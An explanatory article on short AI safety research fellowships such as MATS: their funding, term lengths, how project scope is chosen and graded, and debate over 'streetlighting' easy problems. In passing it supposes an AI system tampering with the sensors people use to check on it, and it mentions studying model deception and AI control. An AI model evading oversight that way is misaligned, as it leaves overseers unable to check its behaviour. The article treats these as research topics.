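# Ten-week AI safety research fellowships and how project scope is fitted to one term

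## What a ten-week research fellowship is

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether caused by the systems themselves or by the people who use them. Many newcomers enter the field through a short research fellowship, which pairs each of them with a mentor, an experienced researcher, for a project of about eight to twelve weeks. Fellows usually work full-time, present their results at the end, and may then apply for funding to continue.

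The best-documented program is MATS, which a nonprofit of the same name runs mainly in Berkeley, California, and London. The name now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and previously stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. By its own count, MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Its more than 100 mentors to date come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from research groups such as Redwood Research. MATS calls its participants fellows, but used "scholars" in its documents until about 2025.

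Fellows vary in education and experience, and some are not newcomers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that the program had 63 fellows out of 429 applicants. Of these, 28% had a PhD or were working towards one, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and 3% had no college education. Almost half were students. When MATS asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, the most common answer, and 21% said work at a technology company outside the field. MATS has since grown, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026.

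Philanthropy has paid much of the cost. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $195,000 for the first round of MATS and $1,008,127 for the second. For the fourth, in summer 2023, it recommended $1,240,840 through one charity and $428,942 through another. MATS staff wrote in 2023 that their funders' preferences partly determined which mentors they took on, and that they largely agreed with those preferences. Mentors then choose fellows to suit their own research, so the choice of mentors narrows the range of problems before fellows have to consider a deadline.

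MATS staff also said in the same 2023 discussion that they expected more of their impact to come from what fellows do later than from what they produce during the program. Some mentors told fellows to worry less about output and to change direction often, as a way of developing judgment. By that standard, a small project that trains a fellow well can be a success even if it contributes little directly to safety.

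### One cohort, from application to symposium

The autumn 2026 cohort finished on 4 December. Applicants had until 7 June to submit a general form, which MATS expected to take one to two hours. On the form they chose one or more of seven tracks, which are broad research areas such as Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance. Applicants who advanced then chose streams within those tracks. A stream is one mentor or a team of mentors, with their fellows and a shared research agenda. Depending on the stream, MATS also asked for interviews, coding assessments, work tests or writing samples. Finally, mentors rank applicants and applicants rank streams, and MATS uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer.

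The MATS fellows started on 28 September. MATS paid them a stipend of $5,000 a month, gave them a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and covered housing, meals and travel. It expects fellows to do 40 hours of research a week, with exceptions for a few candidates who have other commitments.

The mentor guides the project and later judges it, but is absent for most of the work. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Rocket and colleagues found that in the winter of 2023-24 the median fellow reported two hours of communication a week, and the average was three. At two hours a week, a fellow gets about twenty hours of expert attention over a ten-week project.

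Research managers are program staff who help fellows plan and finish their projects without directing the research, which covers some of what mentors have no time for. MATS tried the role in autumn 2023 with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's fellows, asked how the project was going and what was holding it up, and passed the answers on in a weekly report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of Perez's own one-to-one check-ins with fellows, and MATS extended the arrangement to the next cohort. Research managers now meet most fellows and mentors every week.

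Fellows spend less than the full ten weeks on their project. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers ran in autumn 2026, fellows first heard project pitches, then had about a week to try some of them out, and received their assignments from the second week on, which left at most nine weeks. Around the midpoint, fellows traditionally submit a research plan that explains what they intend to do and how it would reduce risk. The term ends with a symposium, and preparing for it takes time out of the final weeks. In March 2024 the symposium was two days of ten-minute talks to peers and local researchers, and for summer 2026 MATS described a poster session. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can move on to the extension, a further funded period of six to twelve months.

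### Eight weeks, ten weeks, twelve weeks

MATS has changed the length of its main term several times. The research phase ran for eight weeks in summer 2023, from 10 July to 1 September, and for ten the following winter, from 8 January to 15 March. It ran for twelve weeks in summer 2026 and ten in autumn 2026, and MATS has planned twelve for winter 2027, from 19 January to 10 April. The term "ten-week fellowship" therefore describes a type of program whose cohorts can run a couple of weeks shorter or longer.

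Some fellows also begin their projects before the term starts. In the winter of 2023-24 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda put 30 candidates through about a month of remote training that ended with a research sprint in pairs. Nanda accepted ten of them for the main term, and accepted pairs continued their sprint projects. Projects in that stream therefore lasted somewhat longer than ten weeks, and selection after the sprint had removed the least promising ones before the main term began.

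MATS began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students concerned with threats to the survival of civilization. SERI launched in May 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, and has long run a summer research program for undergraduates. In late 2021, SERI organizers started MATS as a trial in partnership with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The program was called SERI MATS for some time afterwards.

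MATS's ten-week program resembles the summer fellowship run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), but the dates suggest that MATS did not simply copy its length. SERI's 2026 fellowship consisted of ten weeks of full-time research, weekly advice from a mentor, and a poster and presentation at the end. For the second MATS cohort, in summer 2022, SERI scheduled four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial sprint with a mentor, and then eight weeks of intensive research. MATS was still at eight weeks a year later, and moved to ten only in the winter of 2023-24.

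Ten weeks was by then a familiar length elsewhere. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative ran a ten-week summer fellowship, *CERI SRF '22*, in 2022. The University of Chicago's XLab offered one in 2025, and ERA, in Cambridge, will run one from 18 January to 26 March 2027. Campus groups probably settled on ten weeks because it fits comfortably into a university summer. Scheduling also seems to explain MATS's latest ten-week term. Autumn 2026 was the first cohort under a new schedule of three a year, and it had to fit between one that ended in August and another that starts in January. Nothing in this history suggests that anyone based the length on how long it takes to answer a safety question.

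### How other programs compare

Four other programs vary in location and time commitment. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. AI Safety Camp is also online, and participants apply to join teams whose projects have already been chosen. Pivotal Research brings about 25 fellows at a time to an office in London. The fellowship is full-time, according to its *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should handle AI, also hosts fellows in London, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* gives the terms.

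| Program | Main term | Hours a week | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 40 | Research plan midway, presentation at a symposium |
| SPAR, spring 2025 | 3 months | 5 to 20 | Midterm report and final report; poster optional |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 14 weeks | 10 or more | Final presentation |
| Pivotal Research, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | Full-time | Typically a paper or policy brief |
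| GovAI, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Full-time | Report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post |

A program's length in weeks is a poor measure of how much work a project can hold. AI Safety Camp has the longest term in the table, but a participant who puts in the minimum of ten hours a week works about 140 hours, compared with 400 for a MATS fellow. A SPAR participant might work 65 to 260 hours. However, a part-time project has more calendar time for things that effort does not speed up much, such as waiting for an expert to reply or for a long experiment to finish. A team of several people each working ten hours a week can also match the hours of one full-time fellow.

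Fellows' outputs vary as much as their hours. GovAI accepts either an op-ed or a journal article, which need very different amounts of evidence. SPAR made its two reports compulsory because it wanted "legible outputs" from every project, meaning results that outsiders can judge quickly.

### Target problems and proxy problems

Three terms help distinguish two ways that researchers can respond to having only a few months. The *target problem* is the safety question that a fellow or mentor ultimately wants answered. A *proxy problem* is an easier question that they work on instead, hoping its answer will bear on the target. A project's *scope* is what it sets out to answer, the methods it will use and the standard of proof it aims to meet.

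A project from the 2025 round of AI Safety Camp is an example of using a proxy problem. Its lead, Valentin Slepukhin, wanted to contribute to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. The target problem is to understand language models, since they are the networks that matter most for safety, but language is very complicated. Slepukhin proposed instead to study a network that infers a differential equation from how a quantity changes over time. The mathematics there is exact, which should make the network much easier to interpret. Slepukhin openly called the system a toy model that might bring some insight into how networks process language.

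Lessons from the equation network may carry over to language models if the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Slepukhin pointed to, is true. The hypothesis is roughly that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. If it is false, the project could achieve all its goals and researchers could still learn little about the language models that prompted it.

Suppose Slepukhin had instead tried to explain one small behavior in one small language model. That would have narrowed the project's scope without changing its target problem. The result would be modest, but someone with another three months could extend it to a second behavior or a larger model, whereas three more months on differential equations would yield a better account of differential equations. The distinction is not always this clear in practice, because a small enough model can be so unlike the large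 ones that studying it is also a proxy for studying them.

Proxy problems are legitimate, and a short term is only one of the reasons people choose them. Slepukhin's stated reason was the complexity of language. Nanda's stream at MATS in summer 2026 asked what stands in the way of being in a good position by the time AI reaches human-level generality, then took up the part of the answer that researchers can study on today's models. They were limited to today's models because the future ones do not exist yet, which would also limit a two-year fellowship. A proxy problem on a fellowship's project list can therefore be attributed to the short term only if the same people would have picked something else with more time.

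A term of about ten weeks may change which problem fellows work on, or only how far they get with it. If it affects only their progress, an extension or a successor can fairly easily continue the work. If it changes their choice of problem, extra time granted later won't help much, because by then they are partway through a different problem and have good reasons to finish it.

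## Why a fixed term could favour small problems

A fellow who cares only about a large problem can still have good reason to spend ten weeks on a small one. Nobody knows at the start how long a piece of research will take, and estimates are worst for problems unlike any solved before. If only results finished by the end of the term count, the fellow has to weigh each project's value by its chance of finishing in time, which is much lower for the large problem. The small project can therefore be the better choice even though its result would contribute less.

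Career pressure also pushes fellows towards small problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) applies to science the economic finding that rewarding measurable performance draws effort away from work that is harder to measure. Exploratory research is especially likely to lose out, because its importance can be hard to establish before anyone understands its implications. The paper cites a 2016 experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Fellows who will soon need a job or a grant have a similar reason to prefer work that a stranger can judge quickly.

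### A worked example

Suppose a fellow must choose between two projects. The clean project has a well-defined question and familiar methods, and the hard project tackles the target problem directly. Let V be how much a finished result would help with the target problem, with V = 1 for the clean project and V = 3 for the hard one. Unfinished work is worth nothing. The main term ends at week 10, and some fellows get another four months, which takes them to week 27. Then:

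Expected value = V × [P(done by week 10) + q × P(done between weeks 10 and 27)]

Here q is the chance that a fellow whose work is unfinished at week 10 gets the extension. The clean project has a 0.80 chance of being finished by week 10 and a 0.15 chance of needing the extra months. For the hard project, the chances are 0.10 and 0.40. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| Chance of extending unfinished work (q) | Clean project | Hard project |
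|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.845 | 0.66 |
| 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.16 |

With no extension, the clean project is much the better choice, even though the hard result would be worth three times as much. The hard project would be better only if its result were worth more than eight times as much. As q rises, the hard project's expected value grows faster, because most of its chance of success comes after week 10. The two projects are equal when 0.80 + 0.15q = 0.30 + 1.20q, at a q of about 0.48.

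A program's overall acceptance rate for extensions can be very different from q. A program might extend 90% of fellows who have finished something and 30% of those who haven't. If everyone in a cohort took a clean project, it would extend 78% of them, but a fellow considering the hard project would face a q of 0.30 and should still choose the clean one. Fellows choose their projects months before the program decides on extensions, so their choice depends on what they expect q to be. The possibility of an extension can therefore change the choice of problem only if fellows can get one with unfinished work and know that they can.

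The length of the extension also matters. MATS now offers extensions of six to twelve months. If the longer extension raised the hard project's chance of finishing in the extra time from 0.40 to 0.60 and changed nothing else, the tie would come at a q of about 0.30.

Research on academic grants partly supports the idea that time affects ambition. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a life-sciences study in which programs that rewarded long-term success produced more breakthroughs than short grant cycles with predefined deliverables. However, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of researchers about hypothetical grants, found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to pursue riskier projects. The paper suggests that extra time encourages risk-taking only in people who have job security, or enough reputation and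 resources to take risks. Most fellows have neither, so a longer or more likely extension may increase their ambition less than the arithmetic implies.

### What the example leaves out

The clean project's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that unfinished work is worthless. Suppose an unfinished project is instead worth a fifth of a finished one. With no extension, the hard project is then worth 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.84 and the clean project is worth 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84, so the advantage disappears. The value of unfinished work varies a great deal between projects. Half a proof may be useless, whereas a dataset built for an experiment that never ran could save the next person a month of work.

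Mentors can also continue the work, or give it to a fellow in the next cohort. To someone who cares only about the problem, it doesn't matter who finishes, so a mentor who reliably gets unfinished projects completed has much the same effect as a high q. The fellow may care, though, if somebody else gets the paper. So a mentor and a fellow who agree about which problem matters could still prefer different projects.

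The formula also leaves out the option to switch projects. A fellow can spend two weeks on the hard problem, learn something about how hard it is, and fall back on the clean project with eight weeks left. Trying the hard problem is therefore less risky than it appears in the table, if a clean project is ready and the mentor agrees to the switch.

### Three ways a question can shrink

The example describes a fellow who picks a smaller problem at the start. A fellow can also begin with a large question and narrow it midway, or solve a proxy problem and present the result as an answer to the target problem. People who complain about short projects often treat these three cases as one, but they have different causes and leave different evidence.

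A fellow's decision to choose a small project at the start leaves almost no evidence. A paper on a toy system reads the same whether its author rejected a more ambitious project or never considered one. To detect the decision, outsiders would need to know which other projects were available, or what the same person chose when given more time.

Narrowing a project midway is easier to detect, because someone can compare the research plan with the final paper, and it is often good practice. Suppose a fellow sets out to learn when language models deceive their users, and by week five has reliable measurements for one model and one kind of lie. Reporting those measurements would still answer part of the original question. If the fellow switched to a small network trained to give false answers on cue, they would be studying a proxy for deception instead.

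A researcher can choose an excellent project and still overstate the answer in the write-up. Slepukhin avoided this by calling the network that infers differential equations a toy model. If Slepukhin had presented the same results as an account of how language models work, the experiments would have been just as good, but readers might have thought an open question was settled. More time would not necessarily prevent this, since a researcher who wants to impress an employer can exaggerate after a year's work as easily as after ten weeks. An honest title and abstract would do more to prevent it and take almost no effort.

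### Wentworth's streetlight argument

The best-known complaint about easy problems in AI safety applies to far more than fellowships. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay published in December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accuses most of the field of "streetlighting", a term from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth takes it as given that most researchers work on what is easy instead of what might decide humanity's survival, and links to other essays that argue for this. His own essay is about how it could have happened.

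Much of Wentworth's explanation is about selection. In his example, two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

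Alice's story differs from the worked example because she chose the hard problem. Small problems could come to dominate even if every fellow ignored the deadline when choosing, because the people who tackled large ones would leave or lose their funding. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) develops a similar idea in a formal model. Cautious scientists can train students to continue their successful projects, while success on a risky project may be hard to pass on, so cautious styles of work spread. The paper presents this as a way conservatism could arise and does not establish that it did. In a fellowship, the equivalent would be a mentor whose small projects keep producing follow-up questions for the next cohort.

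Wentworth also suggests a psychological explanation, that people flinch from hard problems and then justify working on easier ones. Carol, another invented newcomer, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for instance by saying that the easier version will make useful progress at the margin. The evidence for this explanation is thin. One commenter on the essay asked whether such flinching really happens, and another replied that it absolutely does and that people had more or less admitted it five years earlier, but neither offered more than their own experience.

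Very little of this concerns the length of training programs. The essay mentions MATS once, in a list with AI Safety Camp and short grants, as a place where Alice and Bob might have started. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has brought many people into AI safety. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, because he thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. If he is right, doubling the length of a fellowship would not help much either. His account of recruitment also fits MATS badly. A commenter writing from MATS's perspective replied that only about 20% of its participants over roughly four programs had been undergraduates, and that about half were working professionals.

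The best reply accepts that some streetlighting happens. But researchers have to consider tractability as well as importance, and a later review of the essay argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is simply correct prioritization by tractability. A longer response in the comments points out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong. Those who refuse to change direction may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guesses that this stubbornness has historically harmed the field about as much as streetlighting has.

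In the worked example, this reply is an argument about V. A fellow who gives the hard problem only an even chance of mattering should cut its value from 3 to 1.5. The clean project then scores higher at every q, by 0.95 to 0.75 even when an extension is certain. Wentworth's pessimism has the opposite effect. If Bob's toy results are worth 0.1 to the target problem instead of 1, the hard project scores higher even with no extension, by 0.30 to 0.08. People who disagree this much about the value of each problem will disagree about what fellows should do, even if they agree on every probability of finishing.

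In the same discussion, someone defending Wentworth's position proposed judging work by whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, with all the changes that would bring. That is a reasonable test for a proxy problem, but it is hard to apply in advance. The opposing commenter recalled that when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, nobody could be sure whether its stories were a step towards general intelligence or an amusement.

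Scientists felt pressure to choose safe projects long before these fellowships existed. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found quantitative evidence that a tension between steady productivity and risky innovation shapes which problems scientists choose. A ten-week term might strengthen that tension, but abolishing the term would not remove it. The paper suggests, among other things, funding scientists instead of projects, which would let a researcher abandon one question for a better one without losing support.

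### If the purpose is training

All of this assumes that a fellowship's purpose is to make progress on safety problems within the term, but MATS staff have said they expect more of their impact to come from what fellows do afterwards. If a fellow's aim for the ten weeks is to learn how to do research, a small project that goes all the way from question to write-up may be the best choice available, and the fellow has not chosen it in place of a larger problem they were meant to work on.

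A finished project also helps a fellow get the next position. One commenter on Wentworth's essay, who had recently stopped constantly pursuing papers and was happier for it, still thought a single good paper was very valuable because it shows that a newcomer can do safety research. But they believed that almost all junior researchers chase papers for too long, and said that having to show visible progress for short grants had delayed their own change of approach. They also doubted that the easy problems someone can complete during MATS require the deep understanding that hard ones do. Alice finished nothing, but she at least learned why her problem was hard. If the commenter is right, a fellow could become very good at finishing small projects and still be little better prepared for a large one.

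The training argument depends heavily on whether fellows can later move on from small problems. A physics doctoral student who wanted to enter the field worried in the same comments that applying to MATS would lead to streetlight research. One commenter recommended going even if the project might be useless, since MATS would expose the student to many research directions and to people willing to argue about them, and the student could drop the project afterwards. Another strongly disagreed, saying that the program would use up the student's motivation and surround them with people who would push them towards similar work long after it ended. A third defended mentorship but agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to compete for grants so soon, and wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore without a six-month grant deadline.

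## What the programs' written rules ask of a project

Applicants and fellows describe their projects in a proposal or trial task before the term, a research plan partway through, and a talk or poster at the end. The written instructions for these are good evidence of what programs tell people to value, but weaker evidence of what people do. A form that fellows fill in after choosing a project can do little to change that choice.

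### Stanford's proposal guide

SERI's summer program covers climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. According to its undated guide, applicants must give a research question, a method for answering it, an argument that the project will help reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and their main doubts, all in under 500 words. SERI tells them to choose something they can do well within ten weeks, which it warns is not enough time to figure out how humanity should govern all of AI. It prefers focused work to broad surveys.

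For example, SERI considers it feasible to build toy models of crisis bargaining and use them to look for ways to stop a crisis from escalating quickly, but infeasible to ask which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics.

Unlike the pandemic question, the feasible project has a method. It is also narrower, since pandemic policy includes everything from laboratory safety to vaccine stockpiles. The most important difference may be the standard of success. Finding the best policies would require comparing all the serious candidates, but a search for potential mechanisms succeeds if one of them works in the model. SERI's comparison is a little unfair because it describes a method for one project and gives only a research question for the other, and a student could also build toy models of pandemic policy in ten weeks.

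The toy models also replace the original problem with a proxy. Real governments may not behave like the players in a bargaining model, so a student who followed this example would change the question as well as shrink it. Elsewhere in the guide, SERI praises a proposal to write design specifications for DNA screening, which would make it harder for anyone to release a synthetic pathogen. SERI offers this project as an example of a clear path to impact, but it is an equally good example of narrowing a large question, because it takes on one small piece of the pandemic question and keeps the original target.

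SERI is stricter about a project's relevance to catastrophic risk than about the size of its contribution. It accepts projects that would reduce the risk only very slightly, but says it has to turn down many applications that don't make a compelling case for their relevance. For example, a study of the worst that solar geoengineering could do would qualify, but a study of how climate change affects health in California would not. Applicants also have to think about who would use their findings and for which decisions. These rules apply before the student starts work, and together they favour narrow questions about very large risks.

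AI Safety Camp also asks prospective project leads, in its proposal template, to describe the most and least ambitious versions of their project, a backup plan, and what they will have produced by the end. A lead can return to the ambitious version if the work goes well, and outsiders can compare it with what the team did.

### The MATS research plan

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) contains the instructions and marking scheme for the summer 2024 cohort. Fellows had to submit two to five pages by 19 July, and MATS expected this to take five to eight hours, or about a day. Besides a short description and an abstract, the plan had to contain:

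- a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or a factor that makes one more likely;
- a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the research might reduce that risk, with the main ways it could fail and the reasons for choosing this project in particular;
- the research activities and outputs planned for the program;
- possible further research afterwards, if all of that succeeded.

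MATS had graders mark the plan out of 100.

| Part of the plan | Points | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | Explanations of the work's importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism, key assumptions, possible failures and harms, transparent reasoning |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | Specific and measurable work, enough time and resources, a timeline |

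Graders award the last 40 points using a version of SMART, a common management checklist for setting goals. They check that the fellow has named specific activities, such as training runs, proofs or interviews, and specific outputs, such as a paper or a talk. These should yield enough information to judge whether the project succeeded. The work must be attainable with the time, mentorship and computing funds available. It must also have a tentative timeline, with some idea of how the timeline would change if the research went badly.

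The first two parts carry 60 points between them, but these points do not necessarily favour important problems over finishable ones. On importance, graders check whether the fellow *explains* the potential impact of the work, so a fellow with a minor project could get full marks for explaining its minor impact very well. Tractability earns points in the same part. Graders come nearest to judging the value of the target in the theory of change, where they consider whether the proposed mechanism seems reasonable.

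Attainability depends much less on good writing, because graders have to judge whether the fellow has enough time. MATS does not say how many points each test is worth. If graders divided each part's points evenly among its headings, importance would be worth about 7 points out of 100 and attainability about 13.

A fellow with a hard project can still score well by promising less. The hard project in the earlier worked example had a 10% chance of being finished by week 10, so a fellow who promised the full answer should lose points for attainability. A fellow who promised only two experiments and a post about the results should not, and could put the rest under further research. MATS encourages this by telling fellows to think about the full scope of their agenda, including work they would do after the program. The fellows most likely to score badly are those who can't yet say what a first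 step would produce, which is common in theoretical work. Alice, Wentworth's invented graduate, spent months learning why her problem was hard, and would have struggled to put that on a timeline.

MATS also lets graders count the extension "if appropriate" when they judge whether a project is attainable. That could help a hard project considerably, but fellows write the plan before they know whether they will get an extension. The extension decision also depends partly on the plan, so a fellow who relies on the extra months is assuming the plan will succeed.

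Fellows must explain why they chose their particular project. This instruction seems well designed to reveal when a fellow has settled for an easier problem, since an honest answer might mention a more ambitious project they rejected. But the marking scheme doesn't score this explanation, so fellows can say little about the alternatives without losing marks.

Much of this follows from the plan's second purpose, which was to prepare fellows to apply for funding. MATS modelled it on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that has paid for many fellows' extensions, and wanted even fellows who were not applying to learn to explain their research in a way that appeals to funders. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter of 2023-24, 69% of fellows began the program unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and 82% ended it confident or very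 confident. They credit much of this change to the plan and its workshops. Because funders need to know what a grant will produce and by when, fellows also learn early to describe research in those terms.

### A plan due halfway through

The plan was due halfway through the main term in both the summer of 2023 and the following winter, so fellows in the eight-week summer program had about four weeks left when they handed it in. The 2024 instructions describe the plan as mainly about work that fellows have done and will continue doing in the program, and the question about why they "chose" the project is in the past tense. Most fellows must have been justifying a project already under way.

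A midway plan could still affect the second half of the term. A fellow who has to write a timeline in week four or five may notice that the project won't fit and cut it to one model or one dataset. Switching to a more important project is much less attractive by then, because only half the term is left. The plan is therefore better suited to narrowing a project's scope than to correcting a poor choice of target. Fellows who saw the marking scheme early could have considered it when choosing a project, but that would mean letting a day's paperwork guide the whole term.

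MATS has since moved some of this planning earlier. In 2025, about a month into the program, fellows wrote a short plan covering threat model, theory of change and deliverables, according to MATS's *Program Overview*. In January 2026, MATS told applicants for the twelve-week summer term that most fellows settle a project's scope with their mentor in the early weeks, then revise the plan and refine their questions as they work. The plan is still traditionally due midway, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

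Individual mentors can be stricter. In one stream described on MATS's *Systems Security* page, the mentors pitch example projects, and fellows can modify them and pitch them back. The team must write down and agree on the problem, the hypothesis and a plan for testing it before the fellows begin the research. A weak theory of change is much easier to fix at that stage than in week five. But this requirement may lead fellows to avoid problems that nobody understands well enough to form a testable hypothesis about.

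### What the scores reveal

Graders gave the summer 2023 plans an average of 74 out of 100. Fellows tended to lose the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on the plan of work. For the winter of 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues report a median of 76. By then the threat model was only slightly behind, with a median of 15 out of 20 (75%), compared with 32 out of 40 (80%) for both the theory of change and planned activities.

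The summer result has three possible explanations, and the scores aren't enough to tell them apart. Fellows may have first picked projects they could do and looked for the reasons later. They may have been newcomers who had written plenty of project plans at university or work but had never had to explain how AI might cause a catastrophe. Or the graders, who were mostly former fellows, may have found it easier to spot a gap in an argument about AI risk than an unrealistic timeline in an unfamiliar area.

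In summer 2023, some fellows also put little effort into the plan because they did not intend to apply for an extension or already had funding, and some mentors encouraged their fellows to prioritize the research. MATS largely agreed with those mentors, saying in its 2024 instructions that the plan should not get in the way of research and that the mentor's assessment remains the main measure of whether a fellow should progress. A low score may therefore reflect a sensible use of time, and a fellow whose mentor wanted an ambitious project had little reason to abandon it for a few points.

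Later scores had little connection with other measures of success. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's records, compares scores for research plans (SRP and FRP are two of the program's abbreviations for the plan) with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both put fellows in the same order, was 0.23 in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth, which ran in winter 2026. The correlations with later publications were all close to zero.

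One explanation in the analysis is that the newest marking scheme measures how much a project would reduce risk, while mentors rate how well the fellow carried it out. If so, fellows with the most valuable plans are no more likely than others to impress their mentors or publish. Random variation could also explain the low figures, since no comparison covers more than 100 people. Mentors' ratings are also imprecise. According to the overview of the same analyses, their scores for separate qualities mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had formed a single overall impression. No score in these records directly measures whether a fellow chose an important problem.

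Fellows face less pressure to finish when they present their work at the end. The rules for that summer's closing talks, in MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), explicitly allowed incomplete results. Audience members gave up to 50 points for describing the project and its findings, 30 for explaining why it mattered and 20 for style. MATS did not count the talks towards extensions, but warned fellows that funders' employees might attend and that the talk could help or harm a grant application, so they still had good reason to finish.

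### Entry tasks

The first test of what applicants can finish comes before they have a project. For the winter of 2023-24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and to show what progress they had made. The previous summer, Nanda had told applicants that they were not expected to solve the problem or get impressive results.

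By 2025 the task had grown and applicants had more freedom. Nanda's *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025) gives applicants about twelve hours, with a maximum of twenty, to work on a problem they choose themselves, and includes a long list of suggestions. They submit a write-up and a summary. In Nanda's ideal application, which "teaches me something new", the applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. Nanda also looks for good taste, which includes choosing an interesting problem.

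About 32 people then entered a paid five-week online phase. They spent three weeks preparing part-time, partly through research projects lasting several days, and two weeks on a full-time sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects went on to the twelve-week term. Nanda kept this arrangement for summer 2026, when the online phase ran from 2 February to 6 March, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

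This process rewards people who can find a question that produces a result within hours, and then another that produces one within two weeks. Those skills are useful to a researcher with twelve weeks. But someone whose strength is staying with a confusing problem for a year has no chance to show it, and an applicant who tackled a central question and got nowhere would probably lose to one who learned a modest fact about a small model. The sprint can also affect the choice of problem. In the winter of 2023-24, successful pairs kept their sprint projects, so some fellows had chosen their topic while competing for a place, with two weeks to produce a result.

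Other mentors have set quite different tasks. Rocket and colleagues list one from David "davidad" Dalrymple, who asked applicants for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Jessica Rumbelow asked what someone could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone. Questions like these test whether an applicant can think about a subject, without requiring a small finished result.

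MATS has also tried to test judgment about research directions separately, and in 2026 many empirical streams used a research-taste test in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical line of research. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, from the same unsigned set of analyses, covers 393 people who took the test. Mentors ranked 47% of those in the top band as people they would like to work with, compared with 12% of those in the bottom band. Mentors could see the results, which may explain some of the gap. The scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a composite rating of applicants' research skills, technical ability and soft skills, so the test seems to measure something that a strong application does not reveal.

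For winter 2027, MATS required applicants to the empirical track to take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before applying to streams. Some streams also required a longer research proposal. An applicant can do well on a taste test by recognizing that a large problem is worth years of work, without first solving a small one. But mentors still have to rank the applicants afterwards, and may prefer those who have finished something.

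## How mentors and fellows choose a project

MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows how much say they had over their research direction. About a quarter said they had total creative control, another quarter had picked from a list or taken a project their mentor assigned, and the remaining half were somewhere in between. The following winter, Rocket and colleagues found that mentors most often "shaped" their fellows' research, though some assigned topics or offered a list. Fellows and mentors therefore usually choose the problem together, and the mentor has much more experience of what fits into ten weeks.

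Two fellows' comments from that winter give some idea of the arrangements, though neither fellow could know how a different one would have turned out. One had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow thought this was great for intellectual freedom but would have liked more involvement. The other said their research would have been much less valuable without their mentor's advice on which directions to take.

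Streams differ widely in how they choose projects. In summer 2026, according to MATS, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor working on AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do) proposed several projects but also let fellows pitch their own. In a stream on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, the mentor discussed current research with each fellow and aimed to settle on a topic by week two.

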